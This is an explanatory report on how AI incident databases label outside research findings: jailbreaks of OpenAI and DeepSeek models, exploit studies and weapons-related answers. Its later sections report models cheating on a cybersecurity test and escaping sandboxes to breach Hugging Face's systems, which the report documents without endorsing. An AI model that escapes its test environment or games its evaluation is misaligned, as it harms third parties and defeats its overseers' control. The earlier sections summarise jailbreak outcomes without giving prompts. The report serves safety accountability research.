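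To qualify, an event must be specific, be supported by adequate evidence, and involve an identifiable AI system and harm or credible near harm. The system must also have played an important part. Editors test this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, which is similar to the question behind uplift.

Atherton and McGregor give several rules that bear on outside researchers' findings:

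- A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue.
- A report of a security weakness is generally an issue until an attacker uses the weakness or a real target comes close to harm.
- Editors normally exclude benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing, as well as security demonstrations that lead to no harm or credible near harm outside the test.
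- A deceptive image made for a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, but it can become part of an incident if someone uses it to defraud people.

The guide does not always make clear whether editors should record an excluded demonstration as an issue or leave it out of the database entirely. Editors may also depart from the guide's default rules when following them would make a record less accurate or fair. The rules date from October 2026, so editors handled the findings of 2023 to 2025 under earlier guidance. But the distinction between incidents and issues predates those findings, and Atherton and McGregor kept it.

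### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, spent more than 18 months defining AI incidents and hazards, according to its *Name it to tame it*. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human or other legally protected rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

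*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) said that AIID would align its term "issue" with the OECD's "hazard". AIID's current guide still uses "issue", and the two terms do not quite match. AIID counts a near miss as an incident, but the OECD's definitions make it a hazard because no harm occurred.

The OECD's AI incident monitor draws on news coverage, so nobody needs to submit anything to it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of 2025. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.

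A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out events that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The two models also classify the individual articles, and if those labels differ, the event takes the most common one. If three articles about a study describe a future danger and two describe harm already done, the monitor lists the study as a hazard. The label can depend on how journalists wrote about the study.

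A third model, o3-mini, writes the entry from three articles by different outlets, including a title, a summary, the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the country. To avoid duplicates, the monitor turns each summary into a list of numbers and compares it with earlier ones by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when two summaries are very similar. It finds the ten closest matches, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes a related event. The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A study that attracts attention again months later could therefore be counted twice.

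The OECD says in one place that the monitor records around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records an average of 30. By either figure, the models discard at least 97% of the AI events they process. The OECD does not check the accuracy of the news reports, so an entry is evidence only that the press reported a danger. The OECD also warns of errors and omissions, and says that including an event does not mean it endorses the coverage.

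### Why AVID can store a test result

AVID's basic record is a report, which its *Database* defines as one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence. The failure can happen entirely inside a test, so no one has to be harmed or nearly harmed.

AVID sorts reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples (AIID uses the term differently). An "advisory" is a qualitative assessment based on several incidents. A "measurement" has data and a metric, such as the share of test prompts that defeated a model's refusals. A "detection" is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. Dozens of entries from February 2026 each record how one Chinese model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, performed on a single set of automated test prompts.

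People can fill in AVID's form by hand, but much of the reporting is automated. garak scans language models for weaknesses, and its *Reporting hits* describes a program that turns the results into AVID reports. Since 2023, AVID has also offered a tool that drafts a report from a link to a research paper. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 update that added 277 reports and a newer tool that can draft a report from any web address.

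AVID has a second kind of record, a "vulnerability", for failures that recur. It has paused adding these because researchers have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists weaknesses that attackers can exploit and unintentional failures such as bias. A jailbreak fits this list easily, but dangerous capabilities are harder to place because they often involve a model working well, as when it finds a software flaw on request.

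### AIAAIC and MIT's tracker

The AIAAIC Repository records incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It began in June 2019 as a private project on AI's risks to reputations, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit a case through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. They are especially interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a controversy or backlash. A research finding could therefore qualify because it caused a controversy, even if the model had harmed nobody. As of 2022, entries gave details such as the year, country, sector and operator of the system, according to *Why We Need to Know More* (2022).

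MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from AIID instead of collecting its own. A language model uses these reports to label about 1,600 incidents by cause, type of risk and severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Since the tracker classifies AIID's incidents, a paper that AIID records as an issue rather than an incident would apparently not appear.

Severity is hard to judge, even for people. In a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but ten incidents are too few to show that the labels are reliable across the whole database.

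### One invented paper under each tracker's rules

Suppose a university team publishes a paper on a model already on sale. The team gave the model a description of a known flaw in hospital booking software and asked it for a working exploit. The exploit broke into a private copy of the software in 12 of 20 attempts, and no real hospital was involved.

The paper describes no harm or near harm, so AIID would probably record it as an issue if someone submitted it. The OECD's monitor would miss it unless news outlets covered it. If they did, GPT-4o might well classify it as a hazard, since a working exploit could plausibly lead to an attack on a hospital. The monitor has recorded at least one test result, the comparison of models with virologists.

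AVID could record the 60% success rate as a measurement if its editors considered it a failure for the model to write the exploit. That would be easier to argue if the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests. AIAAIC would be more likely to record the paper if it led to a public dispute, for example over whether the developer had hidden the risk.

The answers change if a criminal then uses the model to attack a real hospital.

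| Tracker | The paper alone | A technician blocks the attack before it does damage | The attack shuts down patient care for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Probably an issue | Incident, as near harm | Incident |
| OECD monitor | Probably a hazard, if the press covers it | Hazard, if the press covers it | Incident, if the press covers it |
| AVID | Measurement, if it counts as a failure | Possible report on the model's part in the attack | Possible report on the model's part in the attack |
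| AIAAIC | Possible, if it causes a controversy | Possible | Likely |
| MIT tracker | Probably no entry | Labels AIID's incident | Labels AIID's incident |

Even the last column depends on whether the model made a difference to the attack. If the criminal could have downloaded an equally good exploit from a public website, AIID's editors might decide that the attack would have happened in much the same way without the model and leave it out. GPT-4's success with one-day vulnerabilities raised the same doubt, because Rohlf had found public exploits for most of them.

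### Dependence on public sources

In 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that most of AIID's reports came from the popular press, and the OECD's monitor uses only news coverage. This favours newsworthy findings. A claim that a model is 11 times as dangerous as its rival is more likely to reach these trackers than a careful trial that finds no clear effect, even if the trial is better evidence. Atherton and McGregor warn that AIID probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and that incidents may have occurred even where it has no records of them.

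AVID depends less on journalists because it can take results directly from testing tools, but someone still has to run the test and share the result. None of these trackers can record a developer's private tests or misuse that nobody has made public. Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents and have too little support from companies and governments. They noted that eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined, which included aviation and nuclear power, do not rely on independent databases alone.

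Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, which now offers another way to report some flaws. It passes reports to organisations that can fix the problem or coordinate a response among the affected companies.

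## What the trackers recorded about these findings

Under their own rules, the trackers should usually classify a test that harmed nobody as an issue in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a hazard in the OECD's monitor and a measurement in AVID. Many entries follow these rules, but several don't. The OECD's monitor lists some tests as incidents because a model wrote something dangerous. AIID lists a test by NBC News as an incident but includes a similar test without an incident number.

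Searches for some findings turned up nothing, which is weak evidence that no entry exists. The OECD monitor held about 19,011 incidents and hazards by mid-November 2026. Language models write the titles of its entries, so a title may lack the words a person would search for.

### Test results that the OECD lists as hazards

The monitor lists Fang and colleagues' study of one-day vulnerabilities as a hazard because nobody had yet reported an attack. The summary in the OECD's entry, *GPT-4 Demonstrated Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities*, gives the 87% success rate and correctly says that GPT-4 worked from public advisories. But the explanation for the label wrongly describes the flaws as zero-days, which have no public advisories. This is a serious mistake because GPT-4 exploited only 7% of the flaws without a description, so the explanation implies an ability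 that it mostly lacked.

The summary also presents GPT-4's ability as unmatched by other models or traditional tools, although the study's comparisons were too weak to establish that.

The OECD also labelled the comparison of models with virologists a hazard, explaining that non-experts might misuse such models to create deadly biological weapons. The label is reasonable because a hazard requires only a plausible route to harm, although the Virology Capabilities Test did not measure what non-experts could do with a model's answers.

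A third hazard entry, the OECD's *AI Language Models Proven More Persuasive Than Humans in Online Debates* (2024), describes a Swiss study. The date and description fit the working paper that Salvi and colleagues had published the month before. According to the summary, models were significantly more persuasive than humans, especially when the models had personal data about their opponents. In the later journal version, GPT-4 had no clear advantage without personal data, so the summary overstates the evidence.

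The OECD treats influence on opinions differently in a newer entry, *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026), which covers Yale-led research on how GPT-4o's summaries of history affect readers' views. The entry's explanation counts this influence as "indirect harm to communities", and the OECD's definition of an incident includes indirect harm. By that reasoning, the shifts in opinion that Salvi and colleagues measured would also count as harm, but the 2024 explanation mentions only possible future harm. The biases in the Yale research were unintentional, while Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 argue for a side, but the OECD's definition does not depend on intent.

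### When the monitor counts a harmful answer as harm

In August 2025, the security company NeuralTrust used a jailbreak to get instructions for making a petrol bomb from GPT-5. The OECD lists *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* as an incident. According to the explanation, the instructions were themselves a harm to communities and might also harm people or property if someone acted on them. Neither the summary nor the explanation mentions anyone acting on them.

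The monitor lists NeuralTrust's result as an incident, although NeuralTrust obtained only a piece of text. This is hard to reconcile with the monitor's listing of the one-day study as a hazard, since Fang and colleagues' agent carried out working attacks, though only on test copies.

Tenable, another security company, got DeepSeek-R1 to write malicious software, including ransomware and a program for recording keystrokes. The OECD's entry on this test, *DeepSeek AI Vulnerability Enables Malware Code Generation* (2025), describes it as a hazard in the summary but classifies it as an incident in the explanation, because of "the realized capability to generate malware". Hazard is the better label under the OECD's definitions, because the ability to generate malware is not itself a harm and the explanation identifies no victim.

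Two entries from 2026 concern biological weapons. One of them, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, appears to cover the transcripts the New York Times published in April, in which chatbots advised scientists. The monitor lists it as an incident, partly because police had arrested someone for planning an attack after consulting AI. The arrest is better evidence of an incident than the transcripts are, although an attack stopped at the planning stage may have harmed nobody. The monitor's explanation also refers to uses that "have led or could lead to significant harm", which covers both incidents and hazards.

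The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* corresponds to the Wall Street Journal's July report on what users had asked ChatGPT. It is also labeled an incident, which is easier to defend here because the requests came from real users instead of testers. But according to the explanation, the answers were accurate and clear enough for users "to potentially carry out", which again describes a danger.

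The virology test and the two sets of chatbot conversations therefore have different labels, although the monitor's summaries do not report that the models' answers injured anyone. Anyone who counts the monitor's incidents to measure harm from AI will include some tests and leave out others.

### Similar articles with different labels

Part of this inconsistency comes from the labels on individual articles, which can decide an event's label. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI App Exposes Unencrypted User Data, Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* shows the labels for 21 articles from February 2025, most of them about one security report on DeepSeek's iPhone app. Fifteen articles are labeled as incidents and six as hazards, so the event is labeled as an incident.

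Some articles with almost the same headline have different labels. AppleInsider's article on how the app "sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers" is labeled an incident, on the grounds that the transmission had already violated users' privacy. MoneyControl's article on the app "sending sensitive user data to Chinese servers" is labeled a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had yet reported actual harm.

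If someone picked two of the 21 articles at random, the chance that they had different labels would be

$$\frac{15 \times 6}{\binom{21}{2}} = \frac{90}{210} \approx 43\%$$

Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between the articles. For example, one article classified as a hazard is a Yahoo Finance piece about a commentator's warning that someone might use DeepSeek's data against the United States. But the result could easily change for an event with less coverage. If the monitor had found only three of these articles, chosen at random, there would have been about an 18% chance that most of them were classified as hazards.

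Two of the articles also mention jailbreaks. The eWEEK article is classified as an incident, and its explanation lists harmful content from jailbreaks among the harms that had already happened. The DataBreachToday article is classified as a hazard, and its explanation describes jailbreaks as a weakness that attackers might exploit.

Findings about R1's refusals may have entered the monitor this way, as a detail in a story about privacy. A search found no separate entry for Cisco's test of R1. Lack of press coverage is unlikely to be the reason, since Fortune (2025) covered the test within two days. The DeepSeek entry closest in date to the test, the OECD's *Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Faces Global Bans Over Privacy and Censorship Concerns* (2025), is about companies and government agencies that had banned the chatbot.

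Three searches also found no entry for Dario Amodei's claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons. News outlets had covered that claim too, and Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’* reposts one of their reports.

### NBC News's test of OpenAI's models

In October 2025, NBC News reported in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* that its reporters had used one short jailbreak on four OpenAI models and obtained hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The reporters also tried it on GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship.

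| Model | How people could use it | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | By downloading the weights | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| o4-mini | In ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | In ChatGPT, after reaching the limit for GPT-5 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | In ChatGPT, as the main model | 0% (0 of 20) |

The article does not give the number of attempts for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 was tested only 20 times, so the jailbreak's true success rate on it could be as high as about 16%. More importantly, ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so someone GPT-5 had refused could reach a weaker model by continuing to use the service.

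The reporters then used the same jailbreak to ask the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok a series of weapons questions, and all of them declined to answer. This shows only that one jailbreak failed on these models, not that they were hard to jailbreak. Cisco, for example, had jailbroken an earlier Llama model on almost every request.

NBC asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, whether ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons would be useful. Most of the companies that ran refusal tests on R1 did not ask an outside expert to do this. Batalis found that many individual steps appeared correct but seemed to come from different sources and would probably not work together. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio agreed that carrying out such instructions remained a major challenge, but thought that an expert with endless patience was still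 more useful than no expert. Both could be right, since a person might still learn from a model whose first answer is wrong.

NBC sent its findings to OpenAI, which had held a challenge that August inviting people to submit vulnerabilities. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm breaks the company's usage policies, and that OpenAI constantly refines its models to address such risks and regularly holds events like the challenge. OpenAI also said o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release.

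The published reply contains no promise to fix this jailbreak. NBC withheld the jailbreak's wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models. For the two gpt-oss models, which have open weights, OpenAI could only improve future releases.

### Why the label on Incident 1238 is doubtful

The AI Incident Database recorded the test as *Incident 1238*, dated 10 October 2025, with NBC's article as the only report. The record lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer, and it lists public safety, the general public, and national security and intelligence stakeholders as the harmed parties. But NBC's article doesn't describe anyone using the answers to hurt people.

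The test arguably qualifies as near harm because the reporters' good intentions, rather than the models' safeguards, prevented harm. But if Batalis was right that the biological instructions would probably not work, they would not readily have led to harm. And if a tester's good intentions were enough to make a test near harm, almost every successful jailbreak of a released model would count as an incident.

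AIID's October 2026 guide would normally exclude a demonstration like this. Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the guide, also edited Incident 1238. He created the record under earlier guidance, so the label may not have been a mistake by the standards of the time. The label was still in place in May 2026, before the guide appeared.

The record's description also goes beyond NBC's article in two places. It refers to "a publicly documented jailbreak prompt", but NBC wrote that people had documented thousands of jailbreaks and did not disclose the one it used. It adds that the findings prompted OpenAI to commit to further mitigation, but OpenAI's reply in the article describes only work it was already doing. The description omits Batalis's doubts.

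These choices also affect MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which builds on AIID's incidents. On the page for Incident 1238, an automatic classification under MIT's scheme puts the test in the category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. It lists AI as the main cause and the intent as "unintentional", although the reporters deliberately set out to get the answers. Anyone counting incidents in this category would have to read the record to learn that this one was a journalistic test.

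### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by pushing them to help with dangerous tasks. The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025) focuses on Anthropic's findings. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning a bomb attack on a sports venue and explained how to weaponise anthrax. Anthropic's testers needed only a few retries or a flimsy excuse, such as claiming the request was for research, to get OpenAI's models to comply.

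Anthropic described the models as "more permissive than we would expect" with clearly harmful requests from simulated users. It was particularly concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, released after the tests, had become much more resistant to misuse. The Guardian gives no success rates, so readers can't check this claim against the tests. NBC's later results support it only for the main GPT-5 model and one jailbreak.

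The tests did not include all the filters that apply in public use. Anthropic acknowledged that safeguards outside the model might block many of the kinds of misuse it had studied. The companies are competitors, but they agreed to test each other's models and both published their findings. They said they did this to make such testing more transparent.

AIID lists the Guardian's article as Report 6186. In March 2026, the report's page showed no associated incident, while the page for NBC's article, copied the same day, linked to Incident 1238. The missing incident number suggests that Report 6186 is classed as an "issue", although the page does not use that term.

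The strongest reason to treat the two tests differently is that NBC used models as the public could use them. AIID emphasises "normal usage conditions" in its description of Incident 1238, while the Guardian warned that the companies' tests did not directly reflect public use. This makes NBC's finding more relevant to customers. But a demonstration still isn't harm, and under the 2026 guide both tests would more naturally count as issues.

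### What AIID recorded about Zurich and DeepSeek

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1043* concerns the University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit. It describes the invented identities, the profiling of users without permission and the alleged departure from the approved research plan, but gives no success rates. It lists the researchers as the deployers and the forum's users as those harmed. The automatic classification labels the incident "intentional" and caused mainly by humans.

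The incident is therefore about how the researchers behaved. They would have deceived the forum's users even if none of their AI-written comments had changed anyone's mind, and AIID could have written almost the same description. If they had obtained consent, there would probably have been no incident, even with the same success rates. So a count of AIID's incidents can't show how persuasive models are.

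In a copy from July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *DeepSeek AI* page lists two incidents, neither of which is about the safety tests of R1. In one, several chatbots, including DeepSeek's, allegedly endorsed suicide to a user in distress. In the other, models invented names for software packages, and people then uploaded packages under some of those names, creating a way to spread malicious software.

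DeepSeek's page in the AI Incident Database (AIID) does not list every incident involving its models. AIID's *National security stakeholders* page includes Incident 1188, in which the American Security Project, a think tank, tested chatbots and found that some, including DeepSeek's R1, repeated Chinese Communist Party propaganda. The incident is missing from DeepSeek's page, possibly because AIID has separate pages for companies and their systems. Incident 1188 is another case in which AIID's editors counted an outside test as an incident.

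The same page lists Incident 1263, in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code in a real operation. Fang and colleagues had warned about this kind of use. The word "incident" fits it far better than it fits a test.

### DeepSeek-R1 in AVID

AVID has five reports on R1, all from 26 May 2025. According to its list, they cover harmful tasks for agents, hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and misuse of a code interpreter. AVID labels each one a "measurement". The reports belong to a batch that also covers GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small, so they are new tests of R1 rather than records of what Cisco or Enkrypt AI had found.

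For the chemistry report, AVID-2025-R0023, the tester used the chemistry questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ho and Berg compared to a science quiz. AVID (2025) gives R1's accuracy as 0.605, with a standard error of 0.024. This puts the 95% interval at about 56% to 65%. WMDP has 3,668 questions in all, but the standard error suggests that the score comes from only about

$$\frac{0.605 \times 0.395}{0.024^2} \approx 415$$

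of them. R1 ran on the servers of another company, Together AI, so the result does not describe DeepSeek's own service.

The score measures R1's knowledge, not whether the model would refuse a harmful request or whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon. The report also doesn't set a score above which that knowledge would be dangerous.

AVID's (2025) entry for GPT-4o mini on WMDP's biology questions has the same format and gives an accuracy of 0.767. The two scores are not comparable because the subjects differ, but together they show that a high score in AVID need not mean that anyone considered the model unusually dangerous. AVID files both under "performance", although a higher score here means more hazardous knowledge.

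AVID's March 2026 list has no section for 2024, the year of the one-day study. Contributors can still add older findings. For example, the first report numbered for 2026 concerns a software flaw dated September 2024.

### A test that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and compromised real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Nobody stole customer data. The OECD's monitor lists the event as an incident.

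This label rests on unauthorised access to a company's computers, which is a clearer harm than the model answers in the entries on jailbreaks. The explanation's classification of the breach as disruption of critical infrastructure is debatable, since the site hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the test itself, so this was not an outside finding. Models also attacked computers during a test in the one-day study, but Fang and colleagues' agent attacked private copies, while OpenAI's models attacked machines that other people were using.

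The breach appears in the monitor at least twice. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), dated 10 August, groups it with other cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot escaped from tests. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles to an entry probably contributed to the double counting.

### The entries side by side

Trackers can change their entries, so the last column gives the date of the copy on which each row relies.

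| Finding | Tracker | Entry | Label | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 exploits one-day flaws | OECD | GPT-4 and real-world vulnerabilities | Hazard | 25 November 2026 |
| Models outscore virologists | OECD | AI and virologists | Hazard | 13 November 2026 |
| Models persuade people in debates | OECD | Persuasion in online debates | Hazard | 27 July 2026 |
| NeuralTrust jailbreaks GPT-5 | OECD | GPT-5 jailbreak | Incident | 24 October 2026 |
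| Tenable gets malware from R1 | OECD | DeepSeek and malware | Hazard in the summary, incident in the explanation | 19 October 2026 |
| Chatbots advise scientists on biological weapons | OECD | Instructions for biological weapons | Incident | 1 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT answers users on poisons and biological weapons | OECD | Detailed instructions and safety failures | Incident | 27 July 2026 |
| DeepSeek's app exposes data, and its model is open to jailbreaks | OECD | DeepSeek app | Incident | 5 April 2026 |
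| Cisco jailbreaks R1 | OECD | No entry found | None | None |
| Amodei's claim about DeepSeek | OECD | No entry found | None | None |
| NBC News jailbreaks OpenAI's models | AI Incident Database | Incident 1238 | Incident | 11 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | AI Incident Database | Report 6186 | No incident shown | 13 March 2026 |
| Zurich researchers post AI comments on Reddit | AI Incident Database | Incident 1043 | Incident | 26 July 2026 |
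| Outside safety tests of R1 | AI Incident Database | No entry found on DeepSeek's page | None | 14 July 2026 |
| R1 answers hazardous chemistry questions | AVID | AVID-2025-R0023 | Measurement | 23 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face | OECD | Hugging Face breach | Incident | 23 July 2026 |

### Did any developer or authority log a finding as an incident?

None of the labels in the table is an official ruling. The OECD is an intergovernmental body, but software assigns its labels. Every entry carries a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. AIID's editors record only allegations. AIID invites responses on its page for Incident 1238, but NBC's article was the only document attached to the page in May 2026.

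The summaries and explanations of the outside findings include no case of a developer or authority formally logging a finding as an incident. By contrast, OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face breach an incident and published an *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August 2026.

There may be formal logs that the public cannot see. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers commit to tracking serious incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, this includes watching media reports, research papers and incident databases. The companies must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. Signatories should therefore notice a study like Fang and colleagues' or an entry like Incident 1238.

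A company does not have to report every finding it notices. After a serious incident, it must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it. Hugging Face could supply all of these details after the breach. Fang and colleagues could describe what GPT-4 did but had no harm or victims to report.
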